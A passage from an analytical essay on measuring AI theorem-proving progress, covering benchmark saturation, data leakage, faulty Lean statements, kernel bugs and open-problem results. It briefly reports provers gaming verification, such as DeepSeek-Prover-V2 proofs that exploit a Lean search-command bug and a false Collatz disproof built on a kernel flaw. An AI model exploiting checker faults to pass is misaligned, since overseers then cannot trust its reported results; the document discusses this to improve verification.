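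Some of the rise clearly did not come from using more computing per problem. Seed-Prover used 18 chip-days per problem to solve 50% of the benchmark, while Seed-Prover 1.5 used 10 and solved 88%, a gain of 2.0 in log-odds with little more than half the computing. These budgets exclude training, so the newer system may still have used more computing overall. For a user who only wants a theorem proved, though, it performed much better and needed less computing to run.

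Even a dollar limit does not fix the amount of computing, since companies change their prices. In AutoformBench, the choice of unit also affects which model looks most efficient. On the tasks that all nine tested models solved, GPT-6 Astra needed the fewest rounds of work, at 0.28 times the median, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost the least, at 0.19 times the median.

### The last 35 problems

The final steps on PutnamBench look enormous in log-odds. Going from 70% to 637 of 672 is a gain of 2.1:

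ln(637/35) − ln(0.70/0.30) = 2.90 − 0.85 = 2.05

Going from 637 to 668 is a slightly larger gain, although it involves only 31 problems:

ln(668/4) − ln(637/35) = 5.12 − 2.90 = 2.22

These two scores were published 15 days apart. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, they would gain 54 in a year, which is absurd as a forecast. The calculation is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the number of unsolved problems, which fell from 35 to 4.

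With so few failures left, a handful of problems can change the log-odds substantially. By the formula used earlier, the standard error at 668 of 672 is about 0.5. In the January run, Logical Intelligence corrected 12 statements that did not match the original competition problems. Counting those 12 as unsolved would lower the score to 656 and the log-odds to 3.7, removing almost two-thirds of the gain. The August score of 672 cannot be placed on the scale because a perfect score has no finite log-odds.

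miniF2F has the same weakness. The difference between BFS-Prover-V2 at 95.1% and Seed-Prover at 99.6% is 11 problems, but it equals 2.5 in log-odds, or about 40% of the whole rise since 2021. A trend for either benchmark should therefore stop well before full marks. On PutnamBench, the scores between 7% and 88% are more useful than those at either end, provided that the forecaster also takes account of the budgets.

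### Harder successors

Researchers have responded with harder tests. Lean-IMO-Bench, which Kung and colleagues published in June 2026, has 60 olympiad-style problems, split evenly between a basic set and an advanced set. The statements need only elementary mathematics, but the proofs tend to be long and depend on unusual ideas. LEAP, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 83.3% of the basic set and 56.7% of the advanced set, or 70% overall. Aristotle, which had earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, solved 48% overall.

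Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own solved only seven problems with 128 attempts at each. Kung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is writing correct Lean, not mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence is that giving the model a correct proof in ordinary language did not increase the number of problems it solved. Their other argument, that models can already solve these problems in ordinary language, is weaker because the model they cite, the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 17.6% on the advanced set.

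AutoformBench, published in November 2026, tests a different ability, translating written proofs into Lean. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources in advanced mathematics, mostly university course notes, and the agent receives the written proof along with the Lean statement. Lean's library lacks much of the theory behind each theorem, so the agent has to define the missing concepts and prove the intermediate results before it can translate the main argument. This supporting material made up 94% of the proof code that GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions relied on.

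GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks (82%) within the limit of $200 per task. The other eight models together solved 216, including only one that Astra did not solve. No model solved the remaining 59. Arnal and colleagues find little sign that models specialise in particular fields. Tasks that required long solutions from Astra were usually ones that few other models could solve, which supports the view that success depends more on missing definitions and lemmas than on the subject. Average success across the nine models was 66.4% on tasks with a single gap to fill and 32.5% on tasks with several.

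Repeated attempts made little difference on this benchmark. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on the 72-task set. For each model, 69 tasks had the same outcome every time, and counting a task as solved if any of the three runs solved it added only one task to the best single run. Running each model only once is therefore less of a weakness here than it would have been for the older provers, whose miniF2F scores rose by several points with more attempts.

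The third successor, lean-eval, is a public leaderboard on the Lean project's website, titled *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. It tests systems on theorems that have known proofs but are hard to prove in Lean. Examples include Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (a continuous map from a disc to itself leaves some point in place) and the existence of Nash equilibria in games. The organisers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. On 1 June 2026 the leader, Seed Prover, had solved 45 problems. By 2 September, Axiom Prover led with 264.

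This almost sixfold rise in three months is hard to interpret as a rate of progress. The organisers accept new problems, so some of the increase may come from a larger set, as in TPTP. According to the lean-eval project notes, a solved problem stays on a team's record even if the team's later submission fails, so scores can never fall. The problem selection is also unfair to one prover, Aristotle, because the organisers usually dropped any problem it could solve with a single query.

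### How long a benchmark stays useful

miniF2F took about four years to go from its first score to 99.6%, and PutnamBench took 25 months to reach full marks. By October 2026, four systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems, so their scores can no longer separate them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found 29 of them highly saturated. Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

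R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, calculated as if the test had √n problems instead of n, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. The measure is near 1 when the top five systems are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are well separated. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when the measure is 0.7 or higher.

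If we apply this roughly to PutnamBench in December 2025, with Aleph at 95% and the original Seed-Prover fifth at 50%, R is about 4.1 and the saturation is practically zero. (Akhtar and colleagues recommend a different error estimate for scores based on repeated attempts, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.) Two weeks later, only four problems were unsolved. A low value therefore shows that a benchmark can still rank today's systems, but not how soon the best one will run out of problems.

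In the study, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. This difference is too small to be statistically reliable, so a benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to how long it will last. Larger test sets were less saturated, which fits their smaller sampling errors, but provers can still reach full marks on a large set. PutnamBench has almost three times as many problems as miniF2F's test half and lasted about half as long. Keeping the test private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

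The first published scores were much higher on the successor benchmarks (70% for Lean-IMO-Bench and 82% for AutoformBench) than on the older ones (29% for miniF2F and under 1% for PutnamBench). If AutoformBench scores rose by 5.5 in log-odds a year, as PutnamBench scores did in 2025, the best score would reach 99% in about seven months. At half that rate, it would take a little over a year. The slower estimate seems more reasonable if researchers keep to the $200 limit, because PutnamBench's gain came partly from growing budgets.

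Lower spending limits could keep AutoformBench useful for longer. Arnal and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose a smaller fixed budget and count how many tasks a model solves within it. Once every leading model solves nearly every task for $200, a limit of $20 or $2 could still separate them. Lower limits would also work for PutnamBench, where a new prover cannot beat a score of 672 out of 672 but could spend less than the average of $74 per problem that Logical Intelligence reported for Aleph in August.

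Manrique and colleagues designed SqueezeBench to have no maximum score. Each of its ten problems concerns a quantity that mathematicians know exactly only in small cases, such as the length of the shortest ruler with n marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. For four marks the answer is 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. The benchmark keeps the best proven lower and upper bounds for each problem, and an agent succeeds by proving a better one, which the next agent has to beat. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 bounds, and agents based on two newer Claude models then improved 19 of them again. SqueezeBench has no overall score, so forecasters have 20 separate histories of improvement to extend instead of one.

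## Tuning, leaked problems and wrong statements

Tuning, leaked problems and formal statements that are easier than the original problems can all make a prover look better than it is. In the studies below, tuning added about 5 percentage points to the score of one classical prover, leaked problems seem to have added 10 to 20 points for many language models on one contest, and faulty statements added 5 to 10 points on miniF2F.

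### Strategies fitted to library problems

Vampire runs a schedule, a list of strategies with a time limit for each. Its developer Andrei Voronkov long built these schedules with a program called Spider, which he described as "a secret weapon" in the CASC competitions. In *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024) rebuilt the method and measured how well the resulting schedules work on problems outside the tuning set.

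Their program picks a problem that its current strategies do not solve and tries random settings until one solves it. It then adjusts the settings to solve that problem faster and runs the resulting strategy on the whole collection. In 20 days on 120 processor cores, it found 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 of 7,866 first-order TPTP problems.

A second program builds the schedule by repeatedly adding the strategy that solves the most new problems per second. Suppose strategy A solves 60 problems in two seconds and strategy B solves 50 in one second, with 30 problems in common. B goes first because it solves 50 per second and A only 30. After that, A would add 30 new problems in two seconds, or 15 per second, so a third strategy that adds 20 in one second goes ahead of it.

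Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 of the problems in about two minutes each. Bártek and colleagues calculate that a schedule built from two hours of searching would solve 5,403 in the same time, and one built from the full 20 days would solve 6,449. With eight cores, as in CASC, the best schedule would solve 6,789, all but seven of the problems that at least one strategy could solve. They conclude that CASC needs many unseen problems each year, or it would mainly test memorisation.

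To measure the loss on unseen problems, the researchers built schedules on a random 80% of the problems, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. They also removed every strategy that the search had found by working on a test problem. With about 32 seconds per problem, the schedules solved 76.1% of the tuning problems and 71.4% of the held-out ones, a loss of 4.7 points. Most of the benefit of tuning remained, since the default strategy solved only 54% in four times as long.

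The researchers then reduced the loss by choosing strategies with a rule that gives more weight to the number of problems solved and less to speed, which favours longer runs of generally strong strategies. The resulting schedules solved 75.1% of the tuning problems and 72.5% of the held-out ones. They solved fewer tuning problems than the original schedules but more held-out ones, so a developer who compared the two only on the tuning problems would have picked the wrong schedules.

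The schedules also relied on lucky timings. When Bártek and colleagues ran the schedule that should have solved 6,789 problems, it solved 6,612. Most of the missing problems had recorded solving times exactly equal to their allotted time, and they usually took longer when measured again.

The loss on truly new problems may exceed 4.7 points, because TPTP contains families of near-identical problems and a random split puts members of the same family on both sides. In the 2025 CASC, Vampire 5.0 solved 77% of the new problems and 92% of the older ones. This gap is consistent with a larger loss, but the 77% figure has a standard error of about 6 points, and the new problems may have been harder.

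The SAT Competition offers a check on whether tuning changes the ranking of solvers. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes a main track with 300 new problems and 100 old ones, and a "No-Limits" track that counted only the new problems. The organisers excluded old problems from the No-Limits track because it admitted programs that might look up stored answers. The same solvers led both tracks, which the organisers take as a sign that old problems do not distort the results.

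This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three-quarters of the main track's problems were also new. The solvers' ranking would stay the same if they all lost equally on new problems, so the check does not measure how much tuning inflates the scores. Entrants supplied many of the new problems, but the organisers took at most 14 from any one contributor, or about 5% of the new set.

### Old and newly set contests

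The simplest test of contamination in language models is to compare their scores on an old contest and a new one. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, and averaged the scores of four answers for most problems. It also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American qualifying exam with 30 problems a year. The 2024 problems had been online long enough for many of the models to have trained on them.

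One year's exam may be harder than another's, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 75% instead, the extra 15 points suggest that it had seen some of the older problems.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest. Balunovic and colleagues think developers are less likely to have included HMMT problems in their training data.

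The size of the typical effect is uncertain. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between two 30-problem exams is about 10 points. Testing many models does not reduce this error much, because they all answered the same questions. If the 2025 AIME happened to suit people better than language models, every model would look contaminated. But that could not explain QwQ-Preview-32B's much larger excess than the others, so there is strong evidence that at least some models had seen the 2024 problems.

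New contests can also include problems similar to ones already online. Using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, the researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers doubt that they affected the overall results. Searching the training data would be more direct, but outsiders cannot do this when a developer keeps the data private.

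A contest's problems are also new only to models released before it. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI released it months after the exam, and MathArena marks such scores as possibly contaminated. This concern does not apply to some of the progress on HMMT 2025. Models released before September 2024 solved less than 10% of its problems, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also came out before the contest, did much better.

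Researchers can also rewrite old problems. For example, they could take a problem about counting the ways to cover a 2 × 10 board with dominoes and lengthen the board to 2 × 11, which changes the answer from 89 to 144. A model that has memorised "89" will fail the new problem, but one that has memorised the method (add the answers for the two previous lengths) will solve both. Balunovic and colleagues therefore argue that rewriting reduces contamination without removing it.

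In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) unintentionally ran a similar test while correcting miniF2F. They revised the written and Lean versions of its problems, then tested models that translate written problems into Lean. Lean experts judged the translations of the 244 test problems. On the revised problems, the share of faithful translations fell from 88.1% to 79.5% for Kimina and from 55.3% to 51.6% for Herald, both specialised translators, but rose from 46.3% to 51.6% for OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini. If the revised problems were just harder to translate, o4-mini should have done worse too. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialised translators had trained on the original problems.

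### Memorised proofs

A model can score on contests like the AIME by remembering the numerical answer, but Lean also requires a proof that the answer is correct. A prover can still translate a written proof it remembers into Lean, or copy a Lean proof it remembers. Ospanov and colleagues published Lean proofs of every problem in their corrected miniF2F, so models trained since November 2025 may have seen them.

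Some tests intentionally use theorems with published proofs. Lean-eval's organisers prefer problems with a public written solution, so its scores partly measure how well a system translates known proofs into formal ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark of formalisation, but the scores are poor evidence that a system can find new proofs.

The better a system can translate a memorised written proof into a formal one, the more the proof helps it. The effect of a leak can therefore grow as systems improve, even when no further problems leak. Written proofs did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own with Lean-IMO-Bench, but GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, could translate most of the much more advanced proofs in AutoformBench. Written solutions to Putnam problems have been public for years, and may have helped the provers of 2024 very little but those of 2026 considerably.

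### False and weakened statements

A Lean statement can differ from the original problem in ways that raise or lower scores. If the Lean statement is false, no prover can prove it, so every score is too low. If it leaves out part of the problem, such as finding when the two sides of an inequality are equal, it is easier to prove, so scores are too high.

Lean's arithmetic makes false statements easy to write. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that a − b + b = a looks true but is false for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. Lean accepts the claim as well formed, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone tries to prove the statement.

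Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements. In the test half, 13 of the 244 statements were unprovable, 40 were simpler than the original problem and another 45 were much simpler. One of their two corrected versions keeps the answers in the statements, and the other requires the prover to find an answer or choose among the options wherever the original contest did. Each prover had 32 attempts per problem.

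| Prover | Original | Corrected, answers given | Corrected, as in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

All five provers scored lower on the corrected statements, but their ranking stayed the same and the measured progress hardly changed. The gain from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to Goedel-Prover-V2 is 1.52 in log-odds on the original statements, and 1.42 and 1.45 on the corrected versions. The faults raised every prover's score, so their effects largely cancel out when the provers are compared.

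The effects of wrong statements do not cancel out near the top of the scale, because 13 unprovable statements limit the highest possible score on miniF2F to 231 of 244, or 94.7%. The reported scores for BFS-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover are 95.1% and 99.6%, so both must have been tested on versions in which some of these statements had been repaired. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) list five widely used versions of miniF2F and complain that researchers often do not name the one they used. The last few points of progress on miniF2F therefore partly reflect repairs to the benchmark.

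Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on miniF2F and four other Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of them came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. Half of these certified faults came from ProverBench, where the problem files contained unproved assumptions that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and counted the same fault in several of them, so the totals are not error rates.

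They then corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on the corrected versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) solved three and Kimina-Prover (8B) solved two. The impossible statements had therefore lowered these provers' scores only slightly, because the provers would have failed most of the problems anyway.

False statements lower a strong prover's score more than a weak one's, but strong provers can also find them. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph disproved 15 of the 672 PutnamBench statements, suggested corrections and proved the corrected versions, which the benchmark's maintainers checked. Without these corrections, no prover could have scored above 657 of 672, or 97.8%. Removing the 15 statements would raise the score of a prover that solves 47 problems only from 7.0% to 7.2%.

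Weakened statements are harder to notice because provers succeed on them. For example, Aristotle solved a Lean version of problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's questions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### What "checked in Lean" covers

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends four checks before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. His Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) responds to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code.

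The most important check is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would still accept the statement, but it would reject any proof of it.

In about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

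Even an expert may be unable to check a statement quickly. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The Lean statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement the best evidence that it is correct. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

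Language models have been unreliable at this kind of check. When Ospanov and colleagues gave Herald up to 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge accepted 97.5% of its translations, while human experts accepted 62.7%.

Buzzard's second check is to compile the code independently. His own computer ran out of memory when he tried this with Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the work until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

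Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the remaining two questions as "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" and "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" A tool called comparator helps answer the first. According to Lean's reference manual, comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, has the kernel check it again outside that environment, and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy.

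Such tools matter because developers train many Lean provers by rewarding any proof that passes, which also rewards exploiting faults in the checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, that relied on a bug in a Lean search command. The bug made the command report success although the kernel had not checked a complete proof. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

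The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Ramana Kumar produced it with the help of AI and published it on 25 July. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so a program could hide an invalid expression there. A second checker, nanoda, examined that part, but the version Kumar used had a different bug and accepted the expression. De Moura reports that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and that Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

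Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI system had found more faults in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. These faults show that a second checker can block errors that the official kernel would accept, but they only partly answer Paulson because they were not false proofs that someone had published.

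Lean now comes with four additional kernels. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so the developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels.

Benchmark organisers could also include some false statements on purpose, since a prover that exploits a bug of this kind could prove those too. CASC already uses false statements this way before each contest.

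Even a valid Lean proof of the right statement does not confirm that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not follow the company's written proof. This is a problem for readers who want to rely on the written proof, but it does not affect benchmark scores, which require only a valid proof of the stated theorem.

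### How leaks affect a forecast

If we know what share of the problems leaked, we can correct a score. Suppose a share L leaked and the model solves all of those problems. If its overall score is p, its success rate on the rest is

q = (p − L) / (1 − L).

For example, a model might score 70% on a test of 100 problems, 10 of which had leaked. If it solved all 10 leaked problems, it solved 60 of the other 90, so its score on the problems that hadn't leaked is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.67.

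Without the leak, the model could have scored anywhere from 60%, if it had solved none of the leaked problems, to 70%, if it had solved them all, so the corrected figure of 67% may be too high or too low. When the leaked problems are mostly easy, as in AIME 2025, the score without the leak is probably close to the original score.

Forecasts depend on changes in scores, so leakage distorts them most when it differs between models. Suppose an old model scores 60% with no leaked problems, and a new model scores 64% after a tenth of the problems have leaked. If the new model solves every leaked problem, its rate on the rest is (0.64 − 0.10)/0.90, which is also 60%. If scores had been rising by 2 points a year, a forecaster would mistake the effect of the leak for two years of progress.

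If the same problems leaked to both an old and a new model, the leak does not create false progress and may hide real progress. Suppose a tenth of the problems leaked and both models solved all of them. If overall scores rose from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.44 in log-odds, compared with 0.47 on the unleaked problems, so the leak makes little difference. But if scores rose from 20% to 70%, the gain is 2.23, compared with 2.77 on the unleaked problems, because half of the old model's successes came from the leak.

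The same reasoning applies to tuning. Successive versions of Vampire have all had schedules tuned to TPTP, so much of the effect should cancel out when we compare them, but it does not when we compare Vampire with a new prover whose developers have barely begun to tune it.

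## New exams and open research problems

New exams and open research problems largely avoid leaked solutions, but each has a weakness as a measure of progress. The exams contain only six to twelve problems, and lists of open problems mix questions that experts have studied for decades with others that hardly anyone has tried.

### Olympiad and Putnam exams

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days. The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026.

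| Year | System | Points | Proofs | Graders | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Formal | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, two mathematicians | Minutes to three days per problem |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Ordinary language | The olympiad's own graders | 4.5 hours a day |
| 2025 | An unreleased OpenAI model | 35 | Ordinary language | Three former medallists | 4.5 hours a day |
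| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the two equal scores in 2025, only Google DeepMind's was officially certified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). RedNote's perfect score is the hardest to compare with the others because Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, doesn't name the graders or give a running time.

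A gain of one problem, or seven points, a year understates how much the systems improved, because the conditions also became harder. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later the models read the original problems and kept to the contestants' time limit. The sample is only six problems, though, so one problem is worth 17 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of a score.

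On 6 December 2025 the company Axiom ran its Lean prover on the new Putnam exam and received the problems from an official proctor as each session began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the prover solved eight of the twelve problems before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. Lean checked the proofs, so the score did not depend on a grader's judgement.

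The prover spent some of the extra time writing out details. One problem took it 518 minutes, longer than the six-hour exam, and the proof runs to 2,054 lines of Lean. Axiom's mathematicians had found the same idea and could sketch it in a couple of paragraphs. Another problem, which nearly all of them failed to solve, took the prover about five hours.

The prover also found an idea that the mathematicians had missed. The problem asks for the smallest k such that 2,025 matrices of size k × k can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. (Two matrices commute if their product is the same in either order.) The mathematicians guessed that the answer was 3 but had constructions for only up to ten matrices. The prover used matrices that project onto unit vectors. Two such projections commute only if their vectors are perpendicular or parallel, so it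 is enough to find a circular arrangement of 2,025 vectors in three-dimensional space where only neighbours are perpendicular.

Aleph reached 95% on PutnamBench about two weeks after the exam. If leaked solutions had caused most of the rise in PutnamBench scores, we would expect provers to do much worse on new Putnam problems, and Axiom's prover did not. This evidence comes from only one exam and a different prover, but it is the most direct check available for the effect of leaks on that benchmark.

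### First Proof

Exam problems have short solutions that their authors already know. The First Proof project tests AI on statements that mathematicians had proved in their own research but not yet published. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. In February anyone could take part, and the organisers neither graded the answers nor checked whether humans had helped the AI. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) calls the February results mixed, with companies' internal systems far ahead of their public ones.

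For the June batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had one attempt and up to 24 hours, without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning that the referee trusted a specialist to fix any mistake without another review.

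One problem concerns weighted coins. Each coin lands heads with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p? This fails for p = 0.6, because two coins of weight ½ reach a total of 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the statement for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did not find this connection but proved the statement for p = 1/k and, with an apparently new argument, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Neither answer settles every value of p, but ProofCouncil's passed, so grading research involves deciding how much progress is enough.

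Such decisions can change a score by a whole problem. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives ProofCouncil six out of ten in June, while Howlett gives it six or seven. The organisers' comparison in October implies seven.

An unpublished problem can still closely resemble published work. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a published proof about paper Möbius bands, and some of them copied its terminology and labels without citing it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems no system solved tended to be further from anything in the literature. A First Proof score therefore partly measures how well a system can adapt known arguments, which is also a large part of ordinary research.

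The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several current models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. CASC selects problems in a similar way, so its problems get harder as provers improve. If the organisers screen every batch this way, scores could stay level while the systems improve.

Scores rose even though the October batch allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with 8 in June. First Proof (2026), the organisers' announcement of the results, reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model on its own each solved two more problems than before, at a lower cost.

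| System | June: solved / cost of all ten | October: solved / cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 / about $3,200 | 9 / $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 / $117 | 7 / $36 |

OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. ProofCouncil's underlying models also changed, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among those it now calls. Most of ProofCouncil's gain may therefore have come from the models rather than from its own design.

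A score on ten problems has a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit a result, is about 56% to 100% for nine correct answers out of ten and 35% to 93% for seven. A system that can solve 35% of such problems would have a 2.5% chance of solving seven or more.

The October results are therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil solves more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. Suppose ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as GPT-6 Astra and two others. If the two systems were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that ProofCouncil was the one to solve both of the extra problems. The rise since June is just as uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, the organisers would need more than 90 problems in each batch.

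Large differences do show up with ten problems. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none in October at a cost of about $2,000. Its interval runs from 0% to 31%, entirely below GPT-6 Astra's. Costs also fell substantially, by 69% for OpenAI's model and about 41% for ProofCouncil, though the problems were not the same.

### The Robbins problem

Open problems come in much larger numbers, but a single success can mislead. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to derive all the usual rules for "or" and "not". The first two say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. The third is

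not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

The question stayed open for about sixty years. In October 1996, William McCune's program EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days. McCune also wrote Prover9.

The problem suited EQP unusually well. It involves only equations, in which EQP specialised, and the program had the first two laws built in, so it did not spend time rearranging terms. The mathematician Steve Winker had also shown that proving any one of several simpler conditions would be enough.

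EQP's solution of the Robbins problem in 1996 did not start a trend. Over the next nearly thirty years, classical provers settled an old challenge only now and then, such as Quaife's geometry theorem in 2019, and TPTP still rated the Robbins problem as unsolved for general-purpose provers in 2024. To tell an isolated success from a trend, we need to know how many problems the programs tried and how many they solved.

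### What counts as an open Erdős problem

The first long list of problems that AI systems worked through was a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the site. People were already marking problems as solved before AI contributed much. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month, though some had been solved years earlier.

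The label "open" is weak evidence that an Erdős problem is unsolved or difficult. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that it roughly means at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and did not find one. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten such problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that one of the problems solved in this period, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and could be solved with known methods.

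The list also keeps growing, so the number of open problems is a poor measure of progress. That number fell only from 685 in October 2025 to 652 in August 2026, even though AI systems and people were solving many of the problems.

The numerator of a success rate can be as unclear as the denominator. A team using Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 problems marked open and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13/700 is not a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions the system found in the literature as well as new ones. Aletheia solved four open problems on its own, or 0.6% of the 700.

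Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report a better-known figure in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their Lean agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem. Volunteers had already written the 353 statements in Lean, so the sample favours problems that are easy to state formally. Some of the statements are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine solutions to seven numbered problems and found only four of those unambiguously resolved.

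### The same conjectures tried again

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and resolved 44 (9%). These results are more useful for measuring progress because other researchers have since run newer models on the same conjectures.

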